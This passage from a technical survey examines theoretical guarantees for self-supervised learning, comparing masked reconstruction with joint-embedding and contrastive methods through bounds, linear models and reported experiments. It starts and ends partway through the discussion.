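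The first term pulls the representation of the visible part towards the hidden token's vector. If the word "goalkeeper" is hidden in two sentences, the term pulls both representations towards the same vector and so towards each other. The second term pushes the representation away from the vectors of the other tokens, as negatives do in InfoNCE.

This case avoids the bi-Lipschitz assumption because the comparison is made directly in representation space. Sharing is also common, since a vocabulary has only tens of thousands of tokens. But not every shared token is informative, as "goalkeeper" links sentences about sport while "the" links sentences on every topic. For this case, Zhang and colleagues analyse a simplified loss that replaces the softmax with squared similarities. They argue for alignment but do not prove a bound on downstream error.

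### Dimensional collapse and the uniformity term

Reconstruction rules out complete collapse but not dimensional collapse. In an example from Zhang and colleagues (2026), every image consists of one patch repeated many times, and no two images use the same patch. Any visible patch then identifies the image, so an encoder can map each image to its own number, and a flexible decoder can map that number back to the image. The reconstruction is perfect even though the representation is one-dimensional.

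A probe can also fail on such a representation. If the representation places two cats at 1 and 3 and two dogs at 2 and 4, the loss is zero, but every threshold misclassifies at least one animal. Even the lowest possible plain reconstruction loss therefore can't by itself guarantee an accurate probe. In experiments on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the effective rank of a masked autoencoder's representations fell steadily during training.

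Zhang and colleagues therefore add the second term of the spectral contrastive loss, computed on visible parts of independently drawn images:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{U}}=\mathcal L_{\text{MAE}}+\lambda\,\mathbb E\,\big[(f(x)^\top f(x^-))^2\big].$$

With $\lambda=1/(4\Lambda)$, the modified loss is at least $\mathcal L_{\text{spec}}/(4\Lambda)$ minus $\varepsilon$, up to a constant. A low value of $\mathcal L_{\text{U}}$ then forces a low spectral contrastive loss on the pairs created by the mask, and the earlier theory applies. The resulting bound concerns the mean classifier, with a majority vote over the visible parts of an image:

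$$\mathcal E\le128\,\Lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{U}}+80\,\alpha+128\,\Lambda\,\varepsilon+\text{const},$$

where $\alpha$ is the probability that the visible part has a different label from the whole image.

This guarantee is for the modified loss. The bound holds for any encoder, including one from plain training, but it includes the uniformity term, which plain training does not control. The last constant is unspecified, so the bound cannot be computed. At the lowest possible loss, the part that depends on the data and the mask is $32\sum_{i>d}\gamma_i^2+80\alpha$, where the $\gamma_i$ are the eigenvalues of the mask-induced augmentation graph. This part exceeds 1 if $\alpha$ is above 1.25%, or if a single eigenvalue beyond the first $d$ is above 0.18.

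For the plain loss, recovery guarantees exist in much simpler models. *The hidden advantage of mask resampling* (2026) studies linear predictors on data made of a weak signal plus noise whose strength varies by coordinate. It proves that every minimiser of the hidden-part loss, averaged over all masks, picks up the signal given a number of samples proportional to the dimension. Ordinary principal component analysis fails on the same data.

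The 2022 experiments support the added term for linear probes. The table compares masked autoencoders with and without it, using Base and Large Vision Transformers. Pretraining lasted 200 epochs on the two ImageNet sets and 2,000 on CIFAR-10, always with $\lambda=0.01$.

| Accuracy, % | Plain loss | With uniformity term |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, CIFAR-10, Base | 61.7 | 70.2 |
| Linear probe, ImageNet-100, Base | 61.2 | 67.5 |
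| Linear probe, ImageNet, Base | 55.4 | 58.5 |
| Linear probe, ImageNet, Large | 62.2 | 65.8 |
| Fine-tuning, ImageNet, Base | 82.9 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning, ImageNet, Large | 83.3 | 83.2 |

The gain disappears when the whole encoder is fine-tuned with labels on the same data. The 2026 paper reports some gain after fine-tuning on a different dataset, such as an increase from 66.0% to 69.4% on iNaturalist, a large collection of species photographs. Accuracy depends heavily on the term's weight. On ImageNet-100, probe accuracy was 65.9% at $\lambda=0.001$ and 67.5% at 0.01, but 45.1% at 0.1. In the theory, $\lambda=0.01$ corresponds to $\Lambda=25$, and the bound then multiplies the loss by 3,200.

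### Why hide three quarters of the image?

Kaiming He and colleagues found in 2021 that masked autoencoders work best when they hide about 75% of an image. In the bound, the mask ratio acts like the strength of the alterations in contrastive learning. Hiding more patches connects the inputs of a class better, which shrinks the leftover eigenvalues, but also raises $\alpha$.

Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this trade-off in a toy model. An image of one of two classes has $P$ patch positions. At each position, it draws a patch at random from a list for its class, and a fraction $q$ of the patches on the list also appear on the other class's list. A part of the image reveals the class if at least one of its patches is specific to the class. If the mask ratio is $\rho$, the eigenvalues of the augmentation graph are 1, then

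$$\gamma_2=\big(1-q^{\rho P}\big)\big(1-q^{(1-\rho)P}\big),$$

and zeros. With four positions and $q=0.5$, raising the mask ratio from 50% to 75% lowers $\gamma_2$ from 0.56 to 0.44 and raises $\alpha$ from 0.125 to 0.25. The theorem states that, if $q^P<1/12$, the bound first falls and then rises as $\rho$ increases from 0.5 to 1.

The model does not explain the figure of 75%. Its patches are independent given the class, as Lee and colleagues assume, so the visible and hidden parts share only the class. The two factors of $\gamma_2$ are the probabilities that the hidden part and the visible part reveal the class, and the eigenvector of $\gamma_2$ is the class direction. The proof counts $\gamma_2$ as leftover, which is correct only for $d=1$, when the representation has no room for the class. With $d\ge2$, nothing is left over at any mask ratio, and the bound contains only the label error,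 which grows with the ratio. Even for $d=1$, the weights in the proof put the minimum at a ratio of about 0.9 or higher, where the bound is still far above 1.

The evidence for that figure comes from estimates on real images. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues divided the average distance between images of the same class by the average distance between images of different classes, using only the patches that remain after masking. This ratio was lowest when the mask hid 70% of the patches. In 2026 they estimated the two terms of the bound directly, using 2,000 images from ImageNet-100 with five random masks each. They used a pretrained network to convert patches into discrete codes, so that different images could share patches. They measured the weight of an edge as the fraction of codes that two hidden parts shared, and the label error as the proportion of pairs of visible parts that agreed on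 more than 90% of their codes but came from different classes.

As the mask ratio rose from 0.5, the sum of the squared eigenvalues beyond the first 1,000 fell steadily and the label error generally rose. Their weighted total was lowest at a ratio of about 0.8. The two estimates, 0.7 and 0.8, lie on either side of 0.75. But the 0.8 estimate divides the eigenvalue sum by the number of nodes, 10,000, which the bound does not do, and a different weighting could move the minimum.

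*Understanding and Enhancing Mask-Based Pretraining towards Universal Representations* (2025) reports that the best masking ratio for one model differs between downstream tasks, so a single best ratio may be the wrong thing to explain. It also notes that earlier theories do not explain why the best ratio depends on model size. The bound of Zhang and colleagues is consistent with the differences between tasks, since $\alpha$ depends on the labels. The dependence on model size does not follow from the bound, because network size enters only through the decoder terms and $d$. The 2025 paper derives the exact test error in a linear regression model of masked prediction. It also proposes drawing the ratio at random from a range during training, which outperformed the best fixed ratio when the range was suitable.

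### Local contrast and feature capture

*Understanding Masked Autoencoders From a Local Contrastive Perspective* (Yue, Bai and colleagues, 2023) also finds an implicit comparison in the reconstruction loss, but within a single image. During training, many different masks hide the same patch. The output at that patch must always match the same pixels, so the outputs under different masks must agree. Because this account does not require different images to have anything in common, it does not explain why inputs of the same class should end up with similar representations.

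They tested it on ImageNet by replacing reconstruction with two explicit losses. One makes the outputs for the same patch agree under two masks, and the other makes the similarities between output patches match those between the original patches. After fine-tuning, this combination reached 82.5% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for ordinary reconstruction. The agreement loss alone led to collapse. The second loss still takes its targets from the pixels, so the replacement doesn't fully remove reconstruction.

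Yue and colleagues also trained autoencoders without masking, in which each patch had to reproduce a larger block of pixels around itself. With the largest blocks, fine-tuning accuracy was 81.8%, compared with 78.6% for a network that started from random weights. Linear probe accuracy, however, was only 5.6%, compared with 55.4% for the masked autoencoder. They conclude that part of the benefit of masking in fine-tuning comes from training the network to attend to nearby patches. Even pretraining on a single image for five epochs gave 81.8% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning accuracy is therefore weak evidence for any theory about how masking groups the inputs of a class, and the linear probe is the more relevant test.

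Pan and colleagues study which features training finds. In their model, each class has two characteristic features, such as the wheel and the front of a car, which appear in different patches. Most images show both clearly, but a fraction $\mu$ shows only one clearly. The encoder is a small convolutional network. They prove that gradient descent on a masked reconstruction loss leads to an encoder in which at least one filter detects each feature and no filter detects more than one. After fine-tuning on labels, the network classifies new images correctly with high probability.

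Supervised training from random weights does worse in the same model. For each class, one of the two features matches the initial filters better, and the network learns that feature but not the other. It fails on about half of the images that show only one feature. If these make up a fraction $\mu$ of all images, its error is about $\mu/2$, or 5% for $\mu=0.1$. In the accompanying experiment, a 50-layer ResNet reached 78.0% accuracy on ImageNet with masked pretraining and 76.2% without it.

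This result covers the plain reconstruction loss, with no uniformity term. Unlike the other reconstruction guarantees, it also analyzes the training dynamics. But it assumes perpendicular features, a two-layer encoder, and the same data distribution for pretraining and the downstream task. It guarantees accuracy only after fine-tuning the whole encoder on labeled data, so it does not bound the linear-probe error $\mathcal E(f)$ of the frozen representation.

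## Reconstruction against joint embedding: when each discards noise

The guarantees for masked pretraining cover only reconstruction, so they don't show whether joint embedding would work better on the same data. In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods for linear encoders, where both training problems have exact solutions. They found that reconstruction relies less on the augmentations than joint embedding does when the irrelevant variation in the inputs is weak, and more when it is strong.

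### Two linear problems

In their model, an input is the sum of a signal and noise, which occupy separate directions of the input space. Noise means any variation that is irrelevant to the downstream task, such as the background of a photograph. The noise is drawn once for each input and appears in both of its views.

An augmentation adds two random disturbances. One can affect every direction. The other is a fresh draw from the data's noise distribution, multiplied by a strength $a$. It is zero at $a=0$ and as strong as the data's own noise at $a=1$.

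The encoder is linear, and its dimension $d$ equals the number of signal directions, so it can keep the whole signal only by dropping all the noise. Joint embedding minimises the mean squared distance between the representations of two views, while keeping the representation's $d$ coordinates uncorrelated, each with variance 1. This constraint prevents collapse, and contrastive losses impose a similar one. Reconstruction trains the encoder together with a linear decoder to recover the full, unaltered input from a view.

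Let $V$ be the covariance matrix of the inputs and $U$ the covariance that the augmentation adds, so that views have covariance $V+U$. The solutions are

$$f_{\text{JE}}(x)=R\,Q_d^\top(V+U)^{-1/2}x,\qquad f_{\text{RC}}(x)=T\,P_d^\top(V+U)^{-1/2}x,$$

where $R$ is any rotation and $T$ any invertible matrix. The columns of $Q_d$ and $P_d$ are the eigenvectors with the $d$ largest eigenvalues of, respectively,

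$$(V+U)^{-1/2}\,V\,(V+U)^{-1/2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad(V+U)^{-1/2}\,V^2\,(V+U)^{-1/2}.$$

The only difference that matters is that reconstruction has $V^2$ where joint embedding has $V$.

### Share against amount

To see what the square does, take one direction in which the data have variance $v$ and the augmentation adds variance $u$. Joint embedding must scale the direction so that its variance across views is 1. The expected squared distance between two views is then $2u/(v+u)$, which is smallest for the direction with the largest

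$$\text{share}=\frac{v}{v+u}.$$

This is the correlation between the two views along that direction, and it plays the role of the eigenvalue $\gamma$ in the spectral theory.

Reconstruction pays an error of $v$ if the encoder drops the direction. If the encoder keeps it, the best decoder shrinks the view by the factor $v/(v+u)$ and leaves an error of $vu/(v+u)$. Keeping the direction therefore saves

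$$\text{amount}=v-\frac{vu}{v+u}=\frac{v^2}{v+u}=v\times\text{share}.$$

Suppose the signal has variance 1 and the augmentation adds 0.25 to it. The augmentation adds only a part of strength $a$ to the noise, so for noise of variance $g$ the share is $1/(1+a^2)$ and the amount is $g/(1+a^2)$.

| Direction | Share, $a=0$ | Share, $a=1$ | Amount, $a=0$ | Amount, $a=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal, variance 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
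| Weak noise, variance 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Strong noise, variance 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 |

When $a=0$, the augmentation leaves the noise unchanged, so the noise is identical in both views and joint embedding learns even the weak noise instead of the signal. Reconstruction discards the weak noise even then, because recovering it would barely reduce the reconstruction error. When $a=1$, joint embedding discards both the weak and the strong noise, but reconstruction still keeps the strong noise.

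### The thresholds

Van Assel and colleagues prove that, as the number of inputs grows, the encoder trained on noisy data converges to the one trained on noise-free data exactly when $a^2$ is above a threshold. Let $\delta$ be the smallest share among the signal directions and $\eta^2$ the smallest amount. For every noise direction, with variance $g$ and a general disturbance of variance $\theta$, the conditions are

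$$a^2>\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}-\frac{\theta}{g}\quad\text{(joint embedding)},\qquad a^2>\frac{g}{\eta^2}-\frac{\theta}{g}-1\quad\text{(reconstruction)}.$$

In the example, $\delta=\eta^2=0.8$ and $\theta=0$. Joint embedding needs $a^2>0.25$ whatever the noise variance. For reconstruction, the threshold on $a^2$ is $-0.375$ at noise variance 0.5, so no augmentation is needed, and 5.25 at noise variance 5. At noise variance 5, the augmentation must therefore add a variance of more than 26.25 for reconstruction, compared with 1.25 for joint embedding.

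The two thresholds are equal when $g=\eta^2/\delta$. In the example this value is 1, the variance of the signal, so reconstruction has the advantage when the noise varies less than the signal.

Joint embedding is unaffected by the size of the noise only because the part of the augmentation aimed at the noise grows with it. Suppose instead that $a=0$ and the augmentation adds 0.25 to every direction. Strong noise then has a share of $5/5.25\approx0.95$, and joint embedding keeps it over the signal. Both the share and the amount now increase with $v$, so both methods keep the directions of largest variance, as principal component analysis (PCA) does.

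If the labels depend only on the signal, an encoder that recovers the noise-free solution gives a linear probe the same accuracy as it would have on noise-free data, though the theorem doesn't bound an error rate directly. The proof needs no assumption that views of different inputs overlap, because the encoder is linear and limited to $d$ directions, much as in Saunshi and colleagues' bound for linear encoders.

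### Labels average the noise away

As the training set grows, a linear model trained on labels converges to its noise-free solution for any $a$, even zero. The noise is independent of the labels, so any chance correlation between them shrinks with more data. With labels of variance 1 and no augmentation, a noise direction adds a squared error of about $1/n$ for $n$ training examples, which is 0.01 for 100 examples and 0.0001 for 10,000.

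The self-supervised solutions use no labels and depend only on $V$ and $U$. More inputs only give a more precise estimate of a matrix that already contains the noise, so if $a$ is below the threshold, the encoder picks the wrong directions even with unlimited data. The abundance of unlabelled data, a common argument for self-supervised learning, therefore helps only once the augmentations are good enough.

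### Experiments with linear models and deep networks

Van Assel and colleagues first tested the theory on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They compressed each image to 50 principal components and appended 50 components of synthetic noise. The noise variance in each direction was at most 1,000 in the weak case and 1,000,000 in the strong case, and the general disturbance went up to 10,000. They then compared the probe's loss on encoders fitted to noisy and to clean data.

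The supervised model closed the gap with enough data at every $a$. Joint embedding needed some minimum $a$ but worked under both weak and strong noise. Reconstruction did well at any $a$ under weak noise but failed under strong noise unless $a$ was very large. The same pattern held for clothing images, handwritten Japanese characters, and measurements of gene activity in single cells. These encoders came from the closed forms and the noise met the theorem's assumptions, so the results mainly confirm the algebra and show how the closed-form solutions behave with limited data.

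To test whether deep networks follow the same pattern, Van Assel and colleagues corrupted photographs at several levels of severity, keeping each image's corruption fixed throughout training. They trained a masked autoencoder (MAE) and two self-distillation methods, BYOL and DINO, for 500 epochs each, then fitted linear probes. The dataset is ImageNet-100 in the paper's text but ImageNet in the results caption.

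| Probe accuracy, %, severity 1 → 5 | Pixelation | Gaussian noise | Zoom blur | Average relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 64.9 → 46.8 | 61.6 → 44.8 | 64.1 → 51.3 | 25.1% |
| BYOL | 66.7 → 58.7 | 67.2 → 56.4 | 70.1 → 63.8 | 12.4% |
| DINO | 68.7 → 60.2 | 67.6 → 59.0 | 69.4 → 64.9 | 10.5% |

The masked autoencoder lost about twice as much as the other two, as the theory predicts for strong noise. But the methods differ in more than their objective. BYOL used a ResNet-50, while DINO and the masked autoencoder used the same Vision Transformer, so architecture can't explain the gap between DINO and the masked autoencoder. Augmentation might explain it, because each method kept its defaults. DINO and BYOL use random blurring and recolouring, while a masked autoencoder relies mainly on cropping and masking. In the model's terms, the joint-embedding methods may have had a larger $a$ as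 well as a lower threshold, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

Pixelation and blur also fit the model poorly, because they destroy detail in the signal instead of adding noise in separate directions. The deep experiment covers only half of the theorem, since it has no setting in which weak noise lets a masked autoencoder beat joint embedding. Even at severity 1, the autoencoder came last on all three corruptions. Van Assel and colleagues attribute the general advantage of joint embedding on ImageNet to irrelevant features already in the uncorrupted photographs, such as backgrounds. That is plausible, but nobody measured whether those features exceed the crossover point.

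Experiments on CIFAR-10 that changed one thing at a time give better support to the claim about augmentations. Van Assel and colleagues corrupted the images, then added a mild version of the same corruption to the augmentations, which corresponds to raising $a$. With SimCLR, this improved accuracy in 67.5% of 80 combinations of corruption and strength. In smaller tests, the figure was 85% for VICReg and 60% for BYOL. The largest gains came with fog. At the highest severity, VICReg's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 70.9%. For spatter and changes of brightness, SimCLR did best without the extra corruption. Van Assel and colleagues note that their theory doesn't cover corruptions like spatter, where the noise and the signal are entangled.

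### Why variance misleads reconstruction on photographs

The thresholds leave open which case photographs fall into. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, argue that in realistic images the directions of large variance are the less useful ones. They projected the images of Tiny-ImageNet onto the leading principal components that explain 90% of the pixel variance, and trained a small ResNet on the result. It reached 45% accuracy. When they kept the trailing components instead, which account for only 20% of the variance, accuracy was 55%. (The two sets overlap slightly.)

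Balestriero and LeCun analyze a linear encoder whose loss is a classification loss plus $\lambda$ times a reconstruction loss. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the solution becomes ordinary least squares on the labels, and as it grows, the solution becomes PCA. The two tasks agree perfectly only if the $d$ leading directions of the images are also the $d$ leading directions of the labels. Balestriero and LeCun also measured how far real datasets are from this condition. For images without backgrounds, such as single digits, the leading directions worked well for classification even when $d$ was only 20% of the input dimension. On Tiny-ImageNet, agreement rose only in proportion to $d$ and became complete only when $d$ equalled the input dimension. Agreement was also worse with more classes and higher resolution.

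If $d$ is large enough, a reconstruction encoder can also encode the useful directions, but it learns them late in training. Balestriero and LeCun found in experiments that autoencoders fitted the high-variance directions first and the rest far more slowly. They offer this as the reason a masked autoencoder's accuracy is still improving after 1,600 epochs on ImageNet.

Because the useful directions have low variance, they also hardly affect the loss. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on ten classes of ImageNet, adding a classification loss on the representation of one autoencoder in each pair. At the same reconstruction error, on both training and test images, accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%. The loss therefore doesn't determine the accuracy of the probe, as was also true of the contrastive losses in the counterexample of Saunshi and colleagues.

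Ghandikota's undergraduate thesis, *The 'Ill-Posed' Reconstruction Gap of Masked Autoencoders*, supervised by Balestriero, repeated this on a larger scale. Across 586 masked autoencoders, probe accuracy varied by 55 to 65 points among models with nearly equal reconstruction error, and the two were only weakly correlated. Some runs included a supervised loss with a positive or negative weight, so the spread shows the range of accuracy that the reconstruction loss permits but overstates how much accuracy varies in ordinary training.

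### Masking changes the ranking and Gaussian noise does not

Balestriero and LeCun also prove that adding Gaussian noise of equal strength to every pixel and training a linear autoencoder to remove it has no effect on the downstream task. Because $u$ is then the same in every direction, the amount $v^2/(v+u)$ always increases with $v$, so the encoder keeps the same directions as PCA at any noise level.

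Masking does change the order in which the encoder keeps directions, because the variance it adds depends on how the pixels relate to one another. Consider images of three pixels and an encoder with $d=1$. The first pixel varies independently with variance 2.5. The other two belong to one object and always have the same value, with variance 1. Without augmentation, the encoder keeps the first pixel, since the shared direction of the other two has a variance of only 2. Now hide each pixel half the time, doubling the visible ones so that the average is unchanged. This adds a variance of 2.5 to the first pixel but only 1 to the shared direction, because half the time one of the two pixels is hidden while the other is doubled, and their errors cancel. The encoder now ranks each direction by its original variance squared, divided by its variance after masking. This gives $2.5^2/5=1.25$ for the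 first pixel and $2^2/3=1.33$ for the shared direction, so the encoder keeps the object.

In practice, the benefit of masking depends on the data. Balestriero and LeCun computed the same kind of solution for random masks on several datasets. Masking improved the agreement between reconstruction and classification on CIFAR-100, where it had been poor. On Arabic digits, where the agreement was already good, hiding patches larger than one pixel made it worse. They conclude that choosing a mask without knowing the task is hard, although their formula can at least identify noise that never helps.

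One remedy is to mask an image's principal components instead of its patches. In *From Pixels to Components*, Bizeul, Sutter and colleagues (2025) hide a random subset of the components and train the network to predict them from the others. Each component spreads over the whole image, so the network can't rely on neighbouring pixels. They report better image classification than with pixel masking.

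### Is reconstruction itself to blame?

*VJEPA* (2026) makes a stronger claim for joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict the representation of one part of the data from that of another, here a later moment from an earlier one. It argues that reconstruction behaves like PCA, while predicting representations behaves like canonical correlation analysis, which finds the features that correlate most strongly across two views. Predicting representations would then ignore noise regardless of its magnitude.

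Canonical correlation analysis ranks features by their correlation, which equals the share in the linear model above. The claim therefore holds only if the noise is less predictable than the signal. A distractor that changes more slowly than the signal would be more correlated between successive moments, so the method would keep it.

*Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (Potapov, Shcherbakov and Kravchenko, 2026) compares the two approaches in a system whose hidden state is known. Four signal variables and four distractor variables evolve over time, and a linear map mixes them into 20 observed numbers. A four-dimensional encoder has to recover the signal. At first the results favoured latent prediction (JEPA). As the distractors grew stronger, the accuracy of a variational autoencoder (an autoencoder with a randomised code) fell to zero, while JEPA's stayed high. Even random projections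 did better than the autoencoder.

With strong distractors, the first four of eight PCA components held the distractors and did about as badly as the autoencoder. Components five to eight held the signal and recovered it better than JEPA did. Reconstruction had therefore kept the signal, but the four-dimensional encoder had too few dimensions to hold it alongside the distractors. Van Assel and colleagues' theorem has the same restriction, since $d$ equals the number of signal directions. A linear probe could pick out the signal from an encoder large enough for both signal and noise, but it would need more labels.

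Potapov and colleagues turned this into a method. Their autoencoder uses all of its larger code for reconstruction, and a learned gate passes the four most predictable features to a predictor. The method matched or outperformed JEPA in their system. They leave open whether this extends to nonlinear data, and the gate has trouble when the distractors vanish, because a constant is perfectly predictable.

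In *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features*, Littwin, Saremi and colleagues (2024) studied deep linear networks in a setting where reconstruction and latent prediction learn similar representations, and found that training by latent prediction is biased towards features with high regression coefficients. In the model of Van Assel and colleagues, the coefficient for predicting one view from the other along a direction is exactly the share $v/(v+u)$, so the training dynamics favour the same features as the closed-form solution.

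*Predictive Closure* (2026) argues that scoring features one at a time is misleading. The colour of a traffic light is hard to predict, but knowing it helps predict whether a waiting cyclist will ride on. In experiments on artificial image sequences, with a representation too small to hold every feature, a hard-to-predict feature became easier to decode as it became more useful for predicting the others. The linear model of Van Assel and colleagues can't produce this effect, because its directions are independent and each has its own score.

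Large models don't show a general advantage for joint embedding either. In *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Pixio, a masked autoencoder with harder prediction tasks and a more capable architecture. It matched or outperformed DINOv3, a leading joint-embedding model trained at a similar scale, on depth estimation, 3D reconstruction, image segmentation and robot learning. These tasks depend on where surfaces and edges lie, so some variation that is noise for image classification may be signal for them.

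Reconstruction also does well on language. Van Assel and colleagues suggest that words are already a compressed form of meaning, so the features that dominate the statistics of text are also the useful ones, whereas textures and lighting dominate the statistics of pixels. This is an interpretation of the theory, since their experiments include no text.

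## Which downstream tasks a contrastive representation keeps

The linear model of Van Assel and colleagues fixes in advance which directions are signal and which are noise, but a real encoder has to serve many tasks, each with its own signal and noise. Achleshwar Luthra, Tomer Galanti and their co-authors study this problem in a series of papers. They start by comparing a contrastive loss with a loss that uses labels, and arrive at a measure of how much of a particular task an encoder keeps.

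### Dropping the negatives of the same class

A contrastive loss pushes two photographs of different cats apart, just as it does a cat and a dog. Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, compare it with a loss that uses labels only to leave out such same-class pairs. They work with the decoupled contrastive loss (DCL), a form of InfoNCE whose denominator omits the positive pair. With embeddings of length one and temperature 1, the two losses are

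$$\mathcal L_{\text{DCL}}=-\mathbb E\log\frac{e^{z^\top z^+}}{\sum_{j\neq i}e^{z^\top z_j}},\qquad\mathcal L_{\text{NSCL}}=-\mathbb E\log\frac{e^{z^\top z^+}}{\sum_{j:\,y_j\neq y_i}e^{z^\top z_j}}.$$

Here $z$ is the embedding of a view of input $i$, and the sums run over the views of the other inputs in the training set. The second loss is the negatives-only supervised contrastive loss (NSCL). It does not pull different cats together, and only stops pushing them apart. For $C$ balanced classes, every encoder satisfies

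$$0\;\le\;\mathcal L_{\text{DCL}}-\mathcal L_{\text{NSCL}}\;\le\;\log\Big(1+\frac{e^2}{C-1}\Big).$$

The proof compares the two denominators. Their ratio is 1 plus the sum over same-class inputs divided by the sum over inputs of other classes. Every term in these sums lies between $e^{-1}$ and $e$, because similarities lie between $-1$ and 1, and there are at least $C-1$ times as many inputs in other classes as in the same class. The second term of the ratio is therefore at most $e^2/(C-1)$.

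The bound is 0.60 for 10 classes, 0.072 for 100 and 0.0074 for 1,000. It holds for any network, data and alterations, but it depends on the temperature. At temperature $\tau$, the same proof gives $e^{2/\tau}$ in place of $e^2$. At the temperature of 0.15 that Garrido and colleagues chose for SimCLR, the bound for 1,000 classes is 6.4. The supervised loss is only about 6.7 higher at complete collapse than at its minimum, so the bound rules out almost nothing there.

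If $d\ge C-1$ and the network can compute any function, then at the minimum of the supervised loss all inputs of a class have the same embedding. The $C$ class embeddings have equal length and are spread as evenly as possible, with a cosine of $-1/(C-1)$ between any two. Inputs of one class end up together even though no term in the loss attracts them to each other. Roughly, this is because they all have the same set of negatives, so the best position for one is the best for all. A linear probe on this representation makes no mistakes on the training set, even with one label per class.

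*Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (Lee, 2025) derives a similar loss from a supervised objective that attracts each input to the average representation of its class and repels it from the closest other class average. Replacing the unknown class average with the average over the input's own views, and then taking upper bounds, gives a loss like InfoNCE whose denominator also omits the positive pair.

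### What a small gap implies

An encoder that minimises the contrastive loss has a supervised loss no greater than its contrastive loss. The encoder that minimises the supervised loss has a contrastive loss at least as large, but this loss exceeds the lowest supervised loss by at most the bound. Contrastive training therefore brings the supervised loss close to its minimum when there are many classes.

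This does not make the probe accurate. The bound holds for every balanced labelling of the training set, including a random one, so with many classes the supervised loss is nearly the same for all of them. If the embeddings that minimise the supervised loss for 1,000 classes of 1,000 photographs each are shuffled at random among the photographs, the contrastive loss does not change, as in the shuffling argument of Saunshi and colleagues. The supervised loss rises by at most 0.0027, compared with a rise of 1.0 from the minimum to complete collapse. But each embedding is now shared by a random mixture of classes, and the best probe's accuracy on the training set falls from 100% to below 1%.

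With few classes, good and bad encoders have different supervised losses, but the bound is loose. In the earlier example with two cats and two dogs on a circle, both encoders have a contrastive loss of $-0.14$. The supervised loss is $-0.69$ for the encoder that separates the classes and $-0.31$ for the one that does not. The bound for two classes is 2.13, far more than the difference between these supervised losses.

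Luthra and colleagues acknowledge that close losses do not imply similar minimisers or similar representations. In their experiments on Mini-ImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, they trained a double-width ResNet-50 with each loss and fitted probes on 100 labelled images per class. Accuracy differed clearly between the losses.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | mini-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of classes | 10 | 100 | 100 |
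| Bound on the gap between the losses | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Probe accuracy after DCL, % | 86.3 | 61.7 | 72.9 |
| Probe accuracy after NSCL, % | 95.6 | 73.7 | 81.3 |

The bound is one-eighth as large for 100 classes as for 10, but the difference in accuracy is between 8 and 12 points in all three columns.

### How closely the trained networks agree

Luthra, Mishra and Galanti compared the representations themselves in a follow-up from October 2025, *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*. They trained pairs of networks, one with the supervised loss and one with the self-supervised loss, from the same initial weights and with the same batches and image alterations. For each network they tabulated the similarities between all pairs of images. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how closely two such tables agree, with 1 for perfect agreement.

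After 1,000 epochs on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the CKA between the DCL and NSCL networks was 0.87. The CKA between the DCL network and one trained with the usual supervised contrastive loss, which pulls all images of a class together, was 0.043. Agreement between DCL and NSCL increased with the number of classes and with the temperature, as the bound on the losses suggests, but declined when training continued much longer. The two networks' weights drifted apart even while their representations stayed similar.

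On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the probe accuracies of the contrastive network (44.6%) and the NSCL network (45.8%) were also close. A network trained on the labels with cross-entropy loss reached 52.6%. Dropping the same-class negatives therefore changed accuracy little, and the labels helped much more when the loss used them fully.

Luthra and colleagues also bound the distance between the two similarity tables during training, for a simplified process that updates the similarities directly instead of the weights. The bound includes a factor equal to the exponential of the summed learning rates divided by $2\tau^2$ times the batch size. For the Tiny-ImageNet run, with batches of 1,024 and $\tau=1$, the exponent is about 29 after 1,000 epochs, so the factor exceeds $10^{12}$. Luthra and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can become vacuous after the first few epochs. The proof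 uses only the number of same-class inputs in each batch, so it gives the same bound for random class labels. Agreement between the two networks is therefore not evidence that the contrastive network has found the real classes.

### Variance along the line between class means

To connect a representation to a particular task, the 2025 papers and their successors look at how the classes lie in it. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ be the average representations of two classes, $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ their covariance matrices, and $u$ the unit vector along the line between the two averages. Two ratios compare the spread within the classes to the distance between them:

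$$V=\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_1+\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_2}{\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2},\qquad\tilde V=\frac{u^\top\Sigma_1u+u^\top\Sigma_2u}{\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2}.$$

The global ratio $V$ includes variance in every direction, while the directional ratio $\tilde V$ includes only variance along the line between the class averages. If the averages are 1 apart and each class has a variance of 0.01 in each of 1,000 directions, then $V=20$ and $\tilde V=0.02$.

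The nearest-mean classifier estimates each class average from $m$ labelled examples and assigns an input to the closest one. If the averages are known exactly, it misclassifies an input only when the input lies more than halfway along the line towards the other average. Variance at right angles to that line has no effect, which is why the directional ratio matters. Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, bound the probability of this error with Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a variable of given variance can exceed its mean by a given amount. Averaged over the two classes, the error is at most $2\tilde V$. (Their paper counts one class's variance at a time, which makes the constant 4.) No bound that uses only the variance can have a smaller constant, because a distribution on two points attains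 Cantelli's limit. For most distributions the bound is loose. With $\tilde V=0.1$ it gives 20%, while two Gaussian classes with equal spread along the line would have an error of 1.3%.

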